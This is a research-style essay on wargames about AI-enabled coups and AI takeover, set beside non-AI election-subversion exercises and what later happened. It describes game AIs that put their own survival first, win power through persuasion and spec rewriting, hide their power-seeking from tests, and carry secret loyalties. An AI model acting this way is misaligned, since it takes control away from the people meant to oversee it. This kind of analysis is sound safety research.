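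None of the three is an evaluation game. That is a pity, because there is a fairly clear standard for judging players in a seizure of power. In the example where a head of government orders a security system to lock out the legislature, evaluators could assess whether the general, the judge and the company's chief executive each did what the law required. The same scene would also suit an alternative conditions game, in which some groups face a system that obeys the leader and others face one that obeys the court.

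### Who could seize power in these games?

Of the three formats, Intelligence Rising gives the most freedom to a player who wants to take over a state. The US team could use a policy action to cancel the next election, but nobody plays Congress, the courts or the army, so the facilitator would have to invent their response, perhaps by calling for another check on internal stability. In the 2019 version, the president and the secretary of defense were separate characters, so one player had the chance to refuse.

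A company such as Alphabet might also make the systems it sells to the Pentagon secretly loyal to its own executives, and the facilitator would resolve the attempt in private. The game represents exclusive access to AI best, because the technology tree records exactly which team has which technology, and secret research lets a team get ahead without the others knowing.

But the game's definition of winning makes players' attempts at dominance hard to interpret. According to the slides, a team wins if it safely develops AGI, whatever it does with the AGI afterward. A president who has a perfectly obedient AGI and no longer needs Congress therefore wins. A company also wins if it keeps its budget three points above everyone else's for a turn. When a player tries to gain dominance, the outcome doesn't show whether the character would have done so or the player wanted to win.

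Two-year turns are also much too long for a coup. The facilitator would have to fit everything of interest in the attempt to depose Gorbachev, such as who hesitated and who changed sides, into one sentence of the summary. The AI Futures Project's rounds of a few months are better for studying how someone prepares to take power, but they are still too long for the coup itself.

That exercise does have a player who can refuse an order. If the president asks the AI to help shut down Congress, the person playing the AI has to decide whether to comply. Adler's character, which puts its own survival first, might well help if the company would replace it for refusing. The players might also hand over power without a coup. The AI Futures Project reports that in some runs governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company, though this would be an AI-enabled coup only if a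 small group had seized that power.

RAND's exercise has the right timescale, with a week between turns, and the right roles, since a president who wanted to break the law would need some of these officials to go along. But it can hardly produce a self-coup, because everyone plays an adviser and the president is never in the room. The committee can recommend emergency measures but can't carry them out, and it never receives an order it might disobey. RAND could change this with little change to the format by writing a second turn in which the president has ignored the committee's advice and told the army's AI systems to close the Capitol. The players would then have to decide whether to stay on the committee.

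## What have AI exercises found about who ends up with power?

Web searches found no exercise from 2025 or 2026 built around an AI-enabled coup. One may exist in private, since governments and companies seldom publish their exercises. The public ones are about AI races, rogue AI systems and national emergencies, but their players still compete to control the strongest AI. In accounts of these exercises, control tends to end up with a government and a company acting together, or with the AI itself.

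### Governments and companies join up

The two governments and two companies in Intelligence Rising start out as separate teams, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states and companies tended to form blocs. An alliance gives each side what it lacks, since the company has the researchers and the technology, and the government has an army and the power to make laws.

Such a bloc would be a good starting point for a self-coup. A president allied with the only company that has very strong AI has almost exclusive access to it before anyone has broken a law. But the company can still refuse to help. Its executives may worry about losing staff or foreign customers, or they may not want to help close a legislature.

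Nationalisation takes away the company's chance to refuse. When the head of government in the example orders a security system to lock out the legislature, the company's chief executive could ask whether the system has a remote switch-off. If the state owned the company, the chief executive would work for the leader who gave the order. People who fear a company with too much power often propose government control, which may be a good remedy but also removes someone who could resist a leader.

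Governments in Intelligence Rising tried to take over companies, and this was easier in China than in the United States. The facilitators expected this difference, as most people who follow the two countries would, and they decide what a nationalisation requires. A facilitator who thinks Beijing would meet less resistance than Washington will ask the Chinese team for an easier roll. The result therefore isn't evidence that the facilitator is right, but players can still find out what follows from the assumption. One consequence is that a Chinese bloc is more likely to have a single person at the top, while an American bloc is more likely to be a bargain between two parties who can each walk away.

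These findings come mostly from memory. Three facilitators pooled their recollections, which are the only record of the 26 games without a written report. Some of those recollections were nearly four years old by the time of the study, and a facilitator is more likely to remember a game that ended in a missile strike than one that ended in a trade deal. The first game also took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and people's ideas about what AI could do changed a great deal before the last one, so a pattern that appeared throughout would deserve more trust than one that appeared only at the beginning or the end.

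### Why nobody waited

International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, and teams broke them. Teams losing the race attacked those that were winning. As far as the facilitators recalled, no team delayed deploying an advanced system over safety concerns.

The rules of the game can explain much of this last result, even though it sounds damning. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has an AGI that would be safe on seven faces of a ten-sided die, and that another turn of safety work would add an eighth. Deploying now gives the team a 70 percent chance of winning, while waiting a turn gives it an 80 percent chance if no rival finishes first. A one-in-eight chance that a rival finishes during that turn cancels the whole benefit of waiting, because 0.8 × 7/8 is 0.7. A turn lasts two years, so a team would have to be confident to put its rivals' chances lower than that.

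The answer changes if players don't mind whose AGI comes first as long as it is safe. If the rival's system would also be safe on seven faces, waiting is always better, since the worst that can happen is that somebody else takes the same risk. Even if the rival's would be safe on only five, waiting is better unless the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of getting there first. So players who never wait are probably trying to win, or they think their rivals are both close behind and careless. Real leaders may also want to win, but the game doesn't show that, because its rules tell players to win.

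The attacks by losing teams have a similar explanation. A team that is about to lose risks little by launching a cyberattack or a war. A real government that comes second in an AI race still has a country to run and a population that a war would endanger. But if it believed the winner would soon rule its country, it would be in roughly the losing team's position, and the game may be fairly realistic. The main question is whether leaders would believe that, which is hard to learn from a game whose rules make it true.

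Treaties broke because each team could keep one of its two policy actions secret every turn, so teams always had a chance to cheat and nobody could check whether the others were complying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that cybersecurity strongly affected how the games went. This matters for coups as well as races. A group hoping to take over a state with AI that nobody else had would need to keep others from stealing it, possibly for years, and secrets were hard to keep in these games.

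Axios was too generous in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" that competition will drive reckless use of unsafe technology, because the designers built a race and gave every player a reason to win it, and the players then raced. The games do show how sensible people justified racing to themselves and when each agreement fell apart.

### The company that players didn't believe in

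In the finding most relevant to AI-enabled coups, players resisted the idea that a single company could get so far ahead in AI that it would decide what happened to everyone else.

Players who expected governments to keep control over AI companies could well be right. A company needs electricity, chips, staff, customers and courts that enforce its contracts, and the government can interfere with each of these. A firm that looked as if it might overtake the state would also draw the attention of people who could use force against it. Many players probably considered these things, and someone who has worked in government is likely to know better than a game designer how quickly a ministry can cause a company serious trouble.

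But the route that worries Forethought, hidden loyalty, doesn't require a company to overpower the state, because the state would buy the disloyal systems for its own army. The government's power to interfere with the company helps much less if the government doesn't know it has a reason to use it. Researchers have demonstrated a small part of this route with AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them, but nobody has demonstrated anything like the whole. Most people in 2020 had never heard of sleeper agents, and a player who hadn't probably wouldn't have found the route convincing in an afternoon's game.

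The players' doubts also affected the games. In Intelligence Rising, companies race ahead unless governments use their few policy actions early. Government players who don't believe a company could outrun them will use those actions on something else. The company then gets ahead, which is the outcome those players had called unrealistic. Some probably leave persuaded, while others are just annoyed with the rules.

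The resistance is evidence about how people in such jobs think, not a forecast or a mere failure of imagination. If officials find a takeover by a company absurd, a chief executive attempting one would have a head start. If they believe in the threat too readily, a president could use that fear to justify a takeover of his own.

### A committee at the top

The AI Futures Project's players found this easier to imagine, perhaps because the exercise begins with one company far ahead of the others. The organisation had run about 25 exercises before it published *AI 2027*. The scenario has two endings, one disastrous for humanity, and the choices of a few powerful people determine which one happens. In the scenario, a small oversight committee drawn from the leading company and the US government ends up supervising the most powerful AI in the world.

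In the scenario, the committee is set up administratively, without force, in response to a reasonable worry that a private company shouldn't be making these decisions alone. Yet even in the better ending, a handful of people use control over AI to hold a position that no voters gave them. It is not obvious at what point leaving such a committee in charge amounts to an AI-enabled coup. Perhaps it does when someone with the legal right to dissolve the committee tries to, and the AI obeys the committee.

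It is difficult for outsiders to tell which parts of the scenario's plot came from the 25 exercises and which came from the authors' own forecasts. The committee would be an interesting finding about how officials respond to a company they are losing control of if players in many separate runs had invented it without prompting, but only an interesting idea if the authors thought of it first and the exercises made it seem plausible.

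The choice of characters also affects who ends up with power. Adler, who played the AI in one run, explains that the organisers chose characters for their influence over AI and its effects. Adler's account mentions no judge or general. Because the game includes only a few characters, the players will mostly settle among them who controls the AI.

Adler's AI character also got better each round at training its own successors, so the president was bargaining with a party that would be stronger at the next meeting and might have helped design its successor. Most leaders would be nervous about a human ally who became more powerful every few months, but the AI in this game had a reason to be included because everyone wanted its help.

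### A pause that worked and a pause that didn't

One participant described two later runs, which show how much the result depends on which government wants to stop AI development. In the first, the organisers gave the United States an administration that was much more frightened of AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

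In the second, called "Optimal China", the organisers gave that fear and competence to China, which regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The American government, the AI companies and the Europeans behaved more or less as the players thought they would in real life, and this time the AIs won easily.

The difference comes from what each side could do without a deal. If talks failed, an American government could go on to win the race at some risk of losing control of the AI, so China was ready to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it for fear of opposing the United States. In the second run, when China was the one asking, it had no comparable threat to make, and it had less computing power and international influence. China could be ahead on safety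 and put everything it had into catching up on computing power, and still be unable to persuade an American leader who didn't care about the danger.

One of the organisers thought that China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal from the start. The exercise also begins only about nine months before AI surpasses humans at nearly everything, which leaves little time for diplomacy. A version that began five years earlier might have given China a better chance. Still, the two runs suggest that a government's goodwill matters less than whether it is in the lead. Each run happened only once, but it is somewhat reassuring that the results are consistent with the simple arithmetic of bargaining.

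Non-nuclear missile strikes in the second run then changed the balance by destroying data centres, and with them much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, even more important. If, for example, a month's production equals 3 percent of the world's chips and half of those chips are destroyed, the next month's production equals about 6 percent of what remains. So destroying a rival's data centres doesn't settle who is in charge, because the chips can be replaced.

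### How the AI won, and who was giving it orders

The AIs in "Optimal China" took over largely by persuasion, earlier than one might expect, when they were very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. By then every important character needed AI advisers because their opponents had them. Whenever the humans fell out, the AIs exploited the quarrel.

The company had written a specification, a document setting out how its AI should behave. The people who could rewrite it were taking advice from the AI, and over time they changed it to match the AI's goals, without anyone disobeying. An AI that follows its specification and lets people correct it may therefore still not be safe. A leader attempting a self-coup may also prefer to have the rules changed by people who are entitled to change them, and a sufficiently persuasive adviser would make that much easier.

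The safety tests missed the AI's power-seeking because the American companies mainly tested for outrageous behaviour. This AI kept to some ethical limits, so it would have avoided such behaviour anyway. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is hard to build a realistic setting for them.

How much weight this deserves depends on how persuasive AI systems become, and the participant wasn't sure they would be as persuasive in reality as they were in the game. Persuasion is awkward to adjudicate because a player speaking for the AI is only as eloquent as a human, so somebody has to rule that the AI's argument would be better than the one the player made. If that ruling is generous, the AI will win through persuasion.

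The same run included the closest thing to an AI-enabled coup in any of these accounts. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, physical control of the computers became important because whoever had it could write the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before any request. The players used OpenAI's published specification as a guide to how the AI would rank its duties, with principles such as human rights above obeying the system prompt.

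This shows fairly precisely what a loyal AI would mean. Whoever was at the keyboard could command an enormous workforce to do anything except what the AI recognised as a violation of people's rights. Plotters in an ordinary coup have to win over colonels one at a time, and the equivalent here was getting into a building. But the higher principle still applied to whoever got in, so the important question for a coup is whether the AI would see an illegal order as breaking it. It probably would if the order were to shut a newspaper, but this is much less clear for an order to "secure" a parliament during an emergency, with a legal opinion attached.

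AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict, which raises the question of how many independent AI actors there would be. Someone who read about the game objected that there would be thousands or millions, because most of an AI's goals would come from its instructions and every user gives different ones. Such a world would be much harder for one person to take over than the game's world, which a few groups dominated.

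One person involved in the run answered that the game had many AIs, but that computing power was very unevenly spread among them. One company's AIs, which all had roughly the same instructions, made up about 20 percent of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five biggest groups controlled about 90 percent of the computing power, the money and the access to powerful people. For part of the game, the public had AI as advanced as anyone's. This made little difference to the result, though it might have if there had been a pause.

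So the disagreement is partly about a measurable quantity. If most AI systems run on a few companies' computers and those companies can give them common instructions, it makes sense to count a handful of factions. If customers set the instructions and the companies can't easily override them, the objection is right, and a plotter inside a company would control far less than one would expect from the number of machines.

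### What officials asked for in an emergency

Girven, who works on RAND's "Day After" exercises, wrote that RAND had run 52 of them in about a year, using nine scenarios, and that their purpose was to prepare, not to predict. The subjects ranged from economic disruption and cyberattacks to rogue AI agents and confrontations between states. None of the subjects Girven names is an attempt to take over the government the players are advising.

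*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario in which players came closest to the question of who ends up with power. The players first learn that China plans to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within a year. They then hear that a leading American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants direct government support.

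The players often wanted to invest public money, relax energy rules and consider giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage wanted the most aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up part of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

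Normal procedures tend to stall illegal orders. A lawyer asks what authority the order rests on, or an official wants a signature, and the delay gives someone time to tell a newspaper. Officials who sincerely believe they have a few weeks to save the country might agree to drop these steps without any thought of a coup, but that would also remove them as obstacles for a president who was planning one. The main conclusions Predd and colleagues draw from the runs concern the race with China and how much time there was to act. They don't cover who within the United States would direct the AGI once the government had paid for it, although the players did want some framework for dealing with the companies.

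RAND's scenario about a deadly cyberattack by rogue AI agents raised the question of emergency powers more directly. Smith and colleagues found that players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut off critical infrastructure. The players realized they didn't know how, and asked for a list of what to unplug and for arrangements with the companies that make and sell the machines, many of them abroad. Some suggested building physical off switches into the products. Their ideas for attacking the AI agents ranged from isolating one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

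A national off switch could help or prevent a coup, depending on who holds it. If a general's robots surround the legislature, somebody outside the plot should be able to stop them. If a president holds the switch alone, he can stop everyone else's machines and leave his own running. Players in two of the runs saw part of this problem, and discussed security and civil rights when the facilitator had them look back and consider what the government might have prepared beforehand. Such worries seem likely to come up more readily then than in the middle of the emergency, when people had just died. This is concerning because real officials would be in the middle of the emergency.

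Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive measures, including preventive ones that caused damage of their own. They wanted to know what side effects their emergency measures would have on society and the economy, but nobody could tell them.

About a third of the 50 participants in those four runs were current or former officials, and the others were analysts, 15 of them junior. But one group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government, three of them at a senior level, so support for shutting things down wasn't limited to researchers who would never have to order it.

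The players' biggest problem was working out who had attacked. If it was China, they thought they should prepare to act first around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once, and they couldn't do both. They wished a private channel to Beijing already existed. The suspects they discussed were China, terrorists, an AI agent acting by itself, or some other source. That other source could have been an American with a secretly loyal AI, but Smith and colleagues don't report any discussion of such a person.

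In the first week, it would be hard to tell whether an AI was secretly working for a plotter or working for itself. Either way, it would take over machines, give no explanation and stay silent when spoken to. A plotter might be glad for everyone to think the AI had gone rogue, particularly if the standard response was to give the president emergency powers. Players asked for a way to trace an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They wanted this to distinguish between foreign enemies, but it would be at least as useful against a domestic one.

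Players in a pandemic scenario also asked for more monitoring. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who faced the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Their top priority was better surveillance for outbreaks, which mostly means testing and early warning. They also proposed more intelligence work, and debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting the models affects everyone and leaves fewer people with access to the strongest AI, while focusing on potential misusers requires watching them.

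In each of these reports, the players ask for a state that can gather more information and act faster. The format encourages this, because facilitators ask advisers to the president what they wish the government had, and few advisers in that position will ask for a stronger legislature. The requests therefore don't show that American officials long for emergency powers. It is fair to conclude, though, that in the sort of crisis RAND imagines, well-meaning people with good reasons would press for more executive control, and a plotter could exploit that pressure without having to create it.

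RAND has also run a European version. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials play members of a cabinet, which in all three countries can make decisions, not just give advice. Organisers could therefore add an unlawful request from the head of government, to see whether ministers would refuse it, without changing anyone's role.

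### Where the public comes in

A seizure of power can also fail because crowds refuse to accept it, but AI exercises provide very little evidence about this. They usually represent the public as a score or as people whom the players must reassure. In two of the four runs of RAND's rogue AI scenario, players discussed how the public would react. Some wanted to encourage civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed and make matters worse. They agreed only that the government would need an effective message.

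Other exercises have focused on people outside government. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes a set of RAND exercises in which players take the roles of business and civil society leaders. In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played through the arrival of AGI to see whether their usual methods would still work. Great-power politics and food shortages kept overriding their efforts, and mass mobilisation ran into political crackdowns and governments that feared unrest under the threat of war.

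That exercise was about animals, but its players used the tools that opponents of a self-coup would also need. If protest works badly whenever a government can point to an emergency, a leader facing an AI crisis has an advantage over protesters even without robots. What one could learn from the exercise depends heavily on how far the crackdowns came from the players rather than the scenario.

AI companies have also begun to rehearse crises, and in some of their scenarios the public is the danger. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) relays an Axios report that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have been working out responses to imaginary crises, including huge cyberattacks carried out with their products and a political revolt after a disaster their AI caused. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and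 said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The companies have some reason to prepare. According to polling that Wilkins cites, 63 percent of American adults support an immediate pause in AI development. It is normal for a company that wants to survive a disaster to plan for angry customers, hostile politicians and people outside its offices. The players' decisions about the revolt are not public. They matter because a company facing both a furious public and a government eager to protect it would be under considerable pressure to join the kind of bloc that forms in Intelligence Rising. A company's rehearsal is also unlikely to include the possibility that its own chief executive tries to take over.

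## What have exercises on seizures of power without AI shown, and did events bear them out?

Several American groups have run exercises in which a president or would-be president is the threat. None of these exercises gives advanced AI a role in the takeover. Because the dates in their scenarios have passed, one can compare what the players did with what real governors, judges and generals did.

### Four versions of the 2020 election

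The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes four exercises from June 2020, five months before Donald Trump stood for re-election against Joe Biden. Rosa Brooks, a law professor who had worked at the Pentagon, and the historian Nils Gilman started the project because they feared that Trump might not accept defeat. Sixty-seven people took part, and each exercise had seven teams of two or three. One team played each campaign, one played each party's elected officials, and the other three played federal employees (civilian and military), the media and the public. A team could try anything. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and the facilitators decided, using dice to add some chance.

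To become American president, a candidate needs the votes of a majority of the 538 electors, whom the states appoint after holding their own elections. Congress counts the electors' votes on 6 January, with the vice president presiding, and the winner takes office on 20 January. Each exercise began from a different election result.

In the scenario where Biden won clearly, Trump's team alleged fraud, then gave up and turned to pardons and business deals. When Biden won narrowly, the team asked three state legislatures to appoint rival electors, and two agreed. Four Republican senators then sided with Biden, the heads of the armed forces leaked that they had discussed resigning, and the Secret Service escorted Trump out of the White House. When the result was unclear, somebody destroyed ballots in Michigan, Republican officials claimed that the vice president could accept or reject electors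 as he pleased, and on 20 January two men claimed to command the armed forces.

In the remaining exercise, Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote by five points, and it was Biden's team that broke the rules. It withdrew his concession, encouraged western states to threaten secession, and persuaded the House of Representatives to award him the presidency. The game ended with nobody sure who was president. Brooks said in The Boston Globe's *A bipartisan group secretly gathered to game out a contested Trump-Biden election* that all the scenarios ended in street violence and political impasse. The project's own summaries are milder, with Biden taking office in two of the four scenarios.

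Biden won the actual election by 306 electors to 232. The players had been mostly right about Trump, who alleged fraud, kept contesting the result into January, and pressed Michigan's legislative leaders and Georgia's governor to overturn it. His lawyer John Eastman wrote a memo urging the vice president to set electors aside, a power Republican players had claimed for him in June. But the players had expected this only in a close election. When they played out a clear Biden win, Trump's team never asked the legislatures for help.

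The exercises were much less accurate about the people around Trump. In them, Republican officials and political appointees mostly did as he wanted. In one game the attorney general, William Barr, had postal ballots seized to stop the count. The real Barr said in December that his department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Trump supporters in seven states signed certificates claiming to be electors, but no legislature appointed rival electors, and the vice president refused to go along. Still, 147 Republicans in Congress voted to reject some of Biden's electors, so the players had some basis for expecting the party to be loyal. The project had warned that it had too few players from the states to know whether legislatures would agree.

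The players expected rival crowds to fight in the cities, but none of the summaries mentions a crowd storming Congress. They also thought Trump might have to be removed from the White House, but he left voluntarily. The exercise in which Biden refused to concede cannot be tested against events, because he won. Nor can the finding that the armed forces would refuse to help Trump, because he never ordered active-duty troops into the cities to keep him in office. The organisers distrusted that finding because their players had just watched military leaders grow cautious after troops and police cleared protesters from a square near the White House on 1 June.

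### The same election, played by the other side

Conservative organisations objected that the organisers' politics had decided the outcome. The Texas Public Policy Foundation called the project "breathless propaganda" and said Trump had promised on television to abide by verified results. It and the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, ran their own simulation with 35 people over seven days and published it as the *79 Days to Inauguration Taskforce Report* (2020).

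In that simulation the violence came from the left, according to Talking Points Memo's *John Eastman And Colleagues Worked On 2020 Election Simulation*. The Bulwark's *Notes on an Authoritarian Conspiracy* describes its climax, in which a wounded Republican congressman comes to the House floor on blood transfusions and casts the vote that re-elects Trump.

Two groups simulated the same election a few months apart, and each found most of the danger on the side it already distrusted. This is strong evidence for the charge of bias against both, but they weren't equally wrong. The crowd that stormed the Capitol supported Trump, and Trump did not keep the promise that the Texas foundation had relied on. *What We Saw Coming*, in Claremont's magazine The American Mind, called the institute's simulation prescient because it foresaw a long period of uncertainty caused mainly by postal voting. There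 was a long period of uncertainty, but Stanford Law School's *Lost, Not Stolen*, by conservative former senators, officials and judges, later examined every claim of fraud and concluded that Trump had lost.

In reply, Brooks told WBUR (2020) that the organisers had recruited members of both parties, journalists and people from big technology companies, so that players would know from experience how their characters behave. The project's report adds that most of its advice concerned Trump because most of the threat seemed to come from him. The game in which Biden's team tried to take the presidency is a better defence, because partisans writing a script would be unlikely to include it. But Bill Kristol, the conservative Brooks named, was one of Trump's best-known opponents, and a Republican who would never work for Trump may not be a good guide to what Trump's staff would do.

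The Claremont exercise did have such a person in Eastman, who took part a few weeks before he advised on overturning the real result. The records of the congressional investigation include an email of 24 October 2020, quoted in Colbert (2020), *Moving Forward*, in which Eastman wrote that he had it on "pretty good authority" that the president and his team already had the simulation's report. His correspondent, Bruce Colbert, who ran a property owners' association in California, also wanted Trump's lawyers to prepare for two of the Transition Integrity Project's games.

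The emails do not show that Eastman got his idea about the vice president from either exercise. Colbert was also working from a law professor's article on disputed elections, so such ideas were in circulation. But the emails make it harder to compare the exercises with events, because people close to the real attempt had read about the exercises and could have used the weak points they identified.

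### A president with a list of plans

Brooks and Gilman ran more exercises before the next election, with the journalist Barton Gellman and the lawyer Miriam Rosenbaum. They held five in May and June 2024 at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The 175 participants included officials from Trump's first administration, former members of Congress from both parties, retired generals, and union and religious leaders. Brooks wrote in *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, published in The New Republic, that organisers matched roles to experience, so that former senators played senators.

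Each exercise began with Trump back in office. Two let the players act in any area, while the others dealt with immigration, the use of soldiers at home, and the government's powers to regulate, investigate and prosecute. The organisers told the president's team to use only actions that Trump had said he supported. The exercises therefore deserve little credit for predicting these actions, which the real president went on to take. The players' own contribution was to work out how everyone else would respond.

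Brooks reported in The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It* that in one exercise, Republican governors joined Democratic ones in refusing to let the president take over their National Guard units, the part-time soldiers whom governors normally command. Events have mostly not borne this out. In June 2025 Trump took control of about 4,000 California Guard troops over the governor's objection and sent them to Los Angeles with 700 Marines. According to the Brennan Center, the governors who protested as he extended the policy to other cities were those of California, Illinois and Oregon, all Democrats. The Republican governor of Texas sent his own Guard troops to Illinois. A few Republicans objected, including Senator Rand Paul.

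In the exercises, courts were slow and usually let the president proceed, and he sometimes ignored their orders. The players were right that courts would be slow. Five days after the California order, a federal judge told Trump to return control of the troops to the governor, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within hours. The judge held a full trial in August, when only about 300 of the Guard troops remained, and ruled in September that the deployment had broken the law against using soldiers as police.

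But the judges were less compliant than the players had expected. A Trump-appointed judge blocked a deployment to Portland, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to allow one in Illinois. Lawyers still disagree about how far judges should defer to a president on such matters, and Braver (2026) was still arguing the question in November in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*.

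The players also saw a plan to detain millions of migrants fail for lack of money and buildings. Congress removed much of that obstacle in July 2025 by approving about $45 billion for detention. The number of detainees rose to a record that year but stayed in the tens of thousands, so the players were right that detaining millions would be difficult, though they shouldn't have treated the budget as fixed.

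Protests consistently backfired in the exercises. The president's team portrayed peaceful marches as riots, using planted troublemakers and faked videos, and the public turned against the marchers. Events have at best half borne this out. In Los Angeles, Trump did describe "violent, insurrectionist mobs" while California officials said they had the situation under control. But millions of people marched against him across the country in June and October 2025, largely peacefully, and no general crackdown followed.

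Government employees in the exercises slowed the president by asking about logistics, budgets and legal authority. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025, though the objections came from the president's own staff rather than from career civil servants, as the exercises had suggested. Zimmer's *When the Republic Almost Fell* summarises New York Times reporting on a proposal to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Will Scharf, a White House aide, warned in memos that the courts would certainly step in and that the administration had little chance of winning. The proposal faded away, although it isn't clear how much the memos had to do with it.

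Brooks concluded that democracy would probably end quietly, with most people unaware or passive. The highly visible deployment of Marines to Los Angeles does not fit that conclusion. But she had also imagined generals losing their posts, university presidents resigning under federal pressure, and investigations of Trump's critics, all of which happened in 2025.

### An exercise that came closer

In the autumn of 2024 the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law held two exercises with more than 30 retired military leaders, officials and other experts. Finkelstein and Soler (2025), in *Federal Troop Deployments to Quell Civil Unrest*, compare one of them with events in Los Angeles. In the exercise, protests begin in a Pennsylvania city, the president says that the police have lost control, the governor refuses to call out the Guard, the president takes it over, and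 the governor sues. Much of this happened in California eight months later. The participants had also warned that a president might bypass the Pentagon's leaders and give orders directly to the commander responsible for North America, and Finkelstein and Soler report that Trump did this.

In the scenario, some Guard members then declared loyalty to the governor, and the president sent the army against them. Neither happened in Los Angeles, where the Guard obeyed. The participants also expected senior officers to follow a court order over a contrary order from the president. Events in Los Angeles didn't test this, because the appeals court suspended the judge's ruling before the officers had to choose.

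Finkelstein and Soler call their exercises predictive, which is fair for the opening moves. But the organisers wrote those moves into the scenario, so their accuracy is evidence of the organisers' foresight. The participants' judgements about courts and officers have a more mixed record.

### A mutiny on film

The exercise in the documentary *War Game* (2024) comes closest to a conventional coup, because part of the armed forces sides with the usurper. The Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' organisation, staged it on 6 January 2023, two years after the attack on the Capitol. The best account of how it worked is Just Security's *The “War Game” Documentary, and Simulating a Worse January 6th*, by a legal scholar who runs similar exercises.

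In the scenario, the loser of the 2024 election alleges fraud and promises pardons to soldiers who desert to him. A serving general tells the armed forces to ignore the president, rioters and some National Guard members break into the Capitol, and mutineers capture an air base in Florida. Former Montana governor Steve Bullock played the president. Former senators and the retired general Wesley Clark advised him for six hours.

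The president's team did remarkably little. It issued statements, readied troops in nearby states without deploying them, and suspended the rebel general, but nobody on screen orders his arrest. The main question was whether to invoke the Insurrection Act, a set of old laws that let a president use soldiers inside the country against rebellion or serious disorder. Five states asked the president to invoke it. He declined, and almost at once the facilitators reported that loyal Guard troops and police had secured the Capitol.

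According to the *Just Security* reviewer, the facilitators and players both seem to have believed that invoking the act would start a civil war. Presidents invoked it in the 1950s and 1960s to enforce civil rights in the South, and no civil war followed. If the reviewer is right, the happy ending reflects the facilitators' theory and is weak evidence about mutinies. But the film shows only 94 minutes of the six-hour exercise, and the president may have given firmer orders in the rest.

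Events have not tested any of this. Trump won the 2024 election, his opponent conceded, and Congress counted the votes without trouble. No general has led a mutiny. Pardons did turn out to be a way of rewarding people who had used force. On his first day back in office, Trump granted clemency to some 1,500 people over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, but he did so after winning an election.

The other political side has since taken up the film's central question, whether to invoke the act. Janessa Goldbeck, who leads the foundation, told Roll Call (*In swing states and beyond, ‘War Game’ sounds a warning*, 2024) that when they made the film they didn't know people on the far right would recommend using the act to police cities run by a president's rivals. By October 2025, the administration was discussing whether to invoke it, according to *Stephen Miller Leading the Charge on Sinister Martial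 Law Moves* (Vaillancourt, 2025). No president had done so since 1992.

### Who plays the usurper, and who plays the soldiers

Organisers found people willing to play a usurper, but few who might have supported one. In *America's Dark Future*, Galen describes playing one of the president's "ideological freaks" in the Brennan exercises, a phrase that suggests he disliked them. In *War Game*, the insurgents were played by Marine and Army veterans who had investigated extremist groups. Such players know a lot about their characters, but they want to alarm the audience, so they might be expected to exaggerate, and perhaps they sometimes did. Yet in the 2020 exercise closest to the real result, the president's team gave up much earlier than the real president did.

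People who later join a real attempt to seize power may not see themselves as doing so. Eastman's exercise treated the left as the threat to the constitution. Inviting more people like him would have given the Transition Integrity Project a better idea of the legal arguments to expect, but he might well have refused to play someone stealing an election.

In these exercises, retired senior officers usually represent the security forces. In the Pennsylvania exercises, they were confident that trust within the chain of command would lead soldiers to respond properly to an illegal order. They may be right, but they served under presidents who rarely tested this, and they can't easily predict what a young Guard member or a general whom the president promoted for loyalty would do. The Transition Integrity Project put soldiers, civil servants and political appointees into a single team of two or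 three people. In *War Game*, the rebel general appears to have been part of the script, and the film shows no player who has to decide whether to follow him. Because these exercises did not represent the different ranks, agent-based models are better suited to studying how defection spreads through them.

When organisers included AI, they treated it as a means of deception. In the Brennan exercises, faked videos helped the president's team discredit protests. The Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections* describes two sessions in Vancouver in September 2025 in which academics and practitioners worked through generative AI's risks to elections.

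In the American exercises, no AI system did an official's or a soldier's job. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI would matter most in that role, and the Brennan results suggest why. Questions about who would pay, where the detainees would go and what law allowed it did much to slow the president there. Brooks advised civil servants and soldiers to ask more such questions, but her advice depends on them still doing the work.

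## How do agent-based models turn individual choices into the collapse of a regime?

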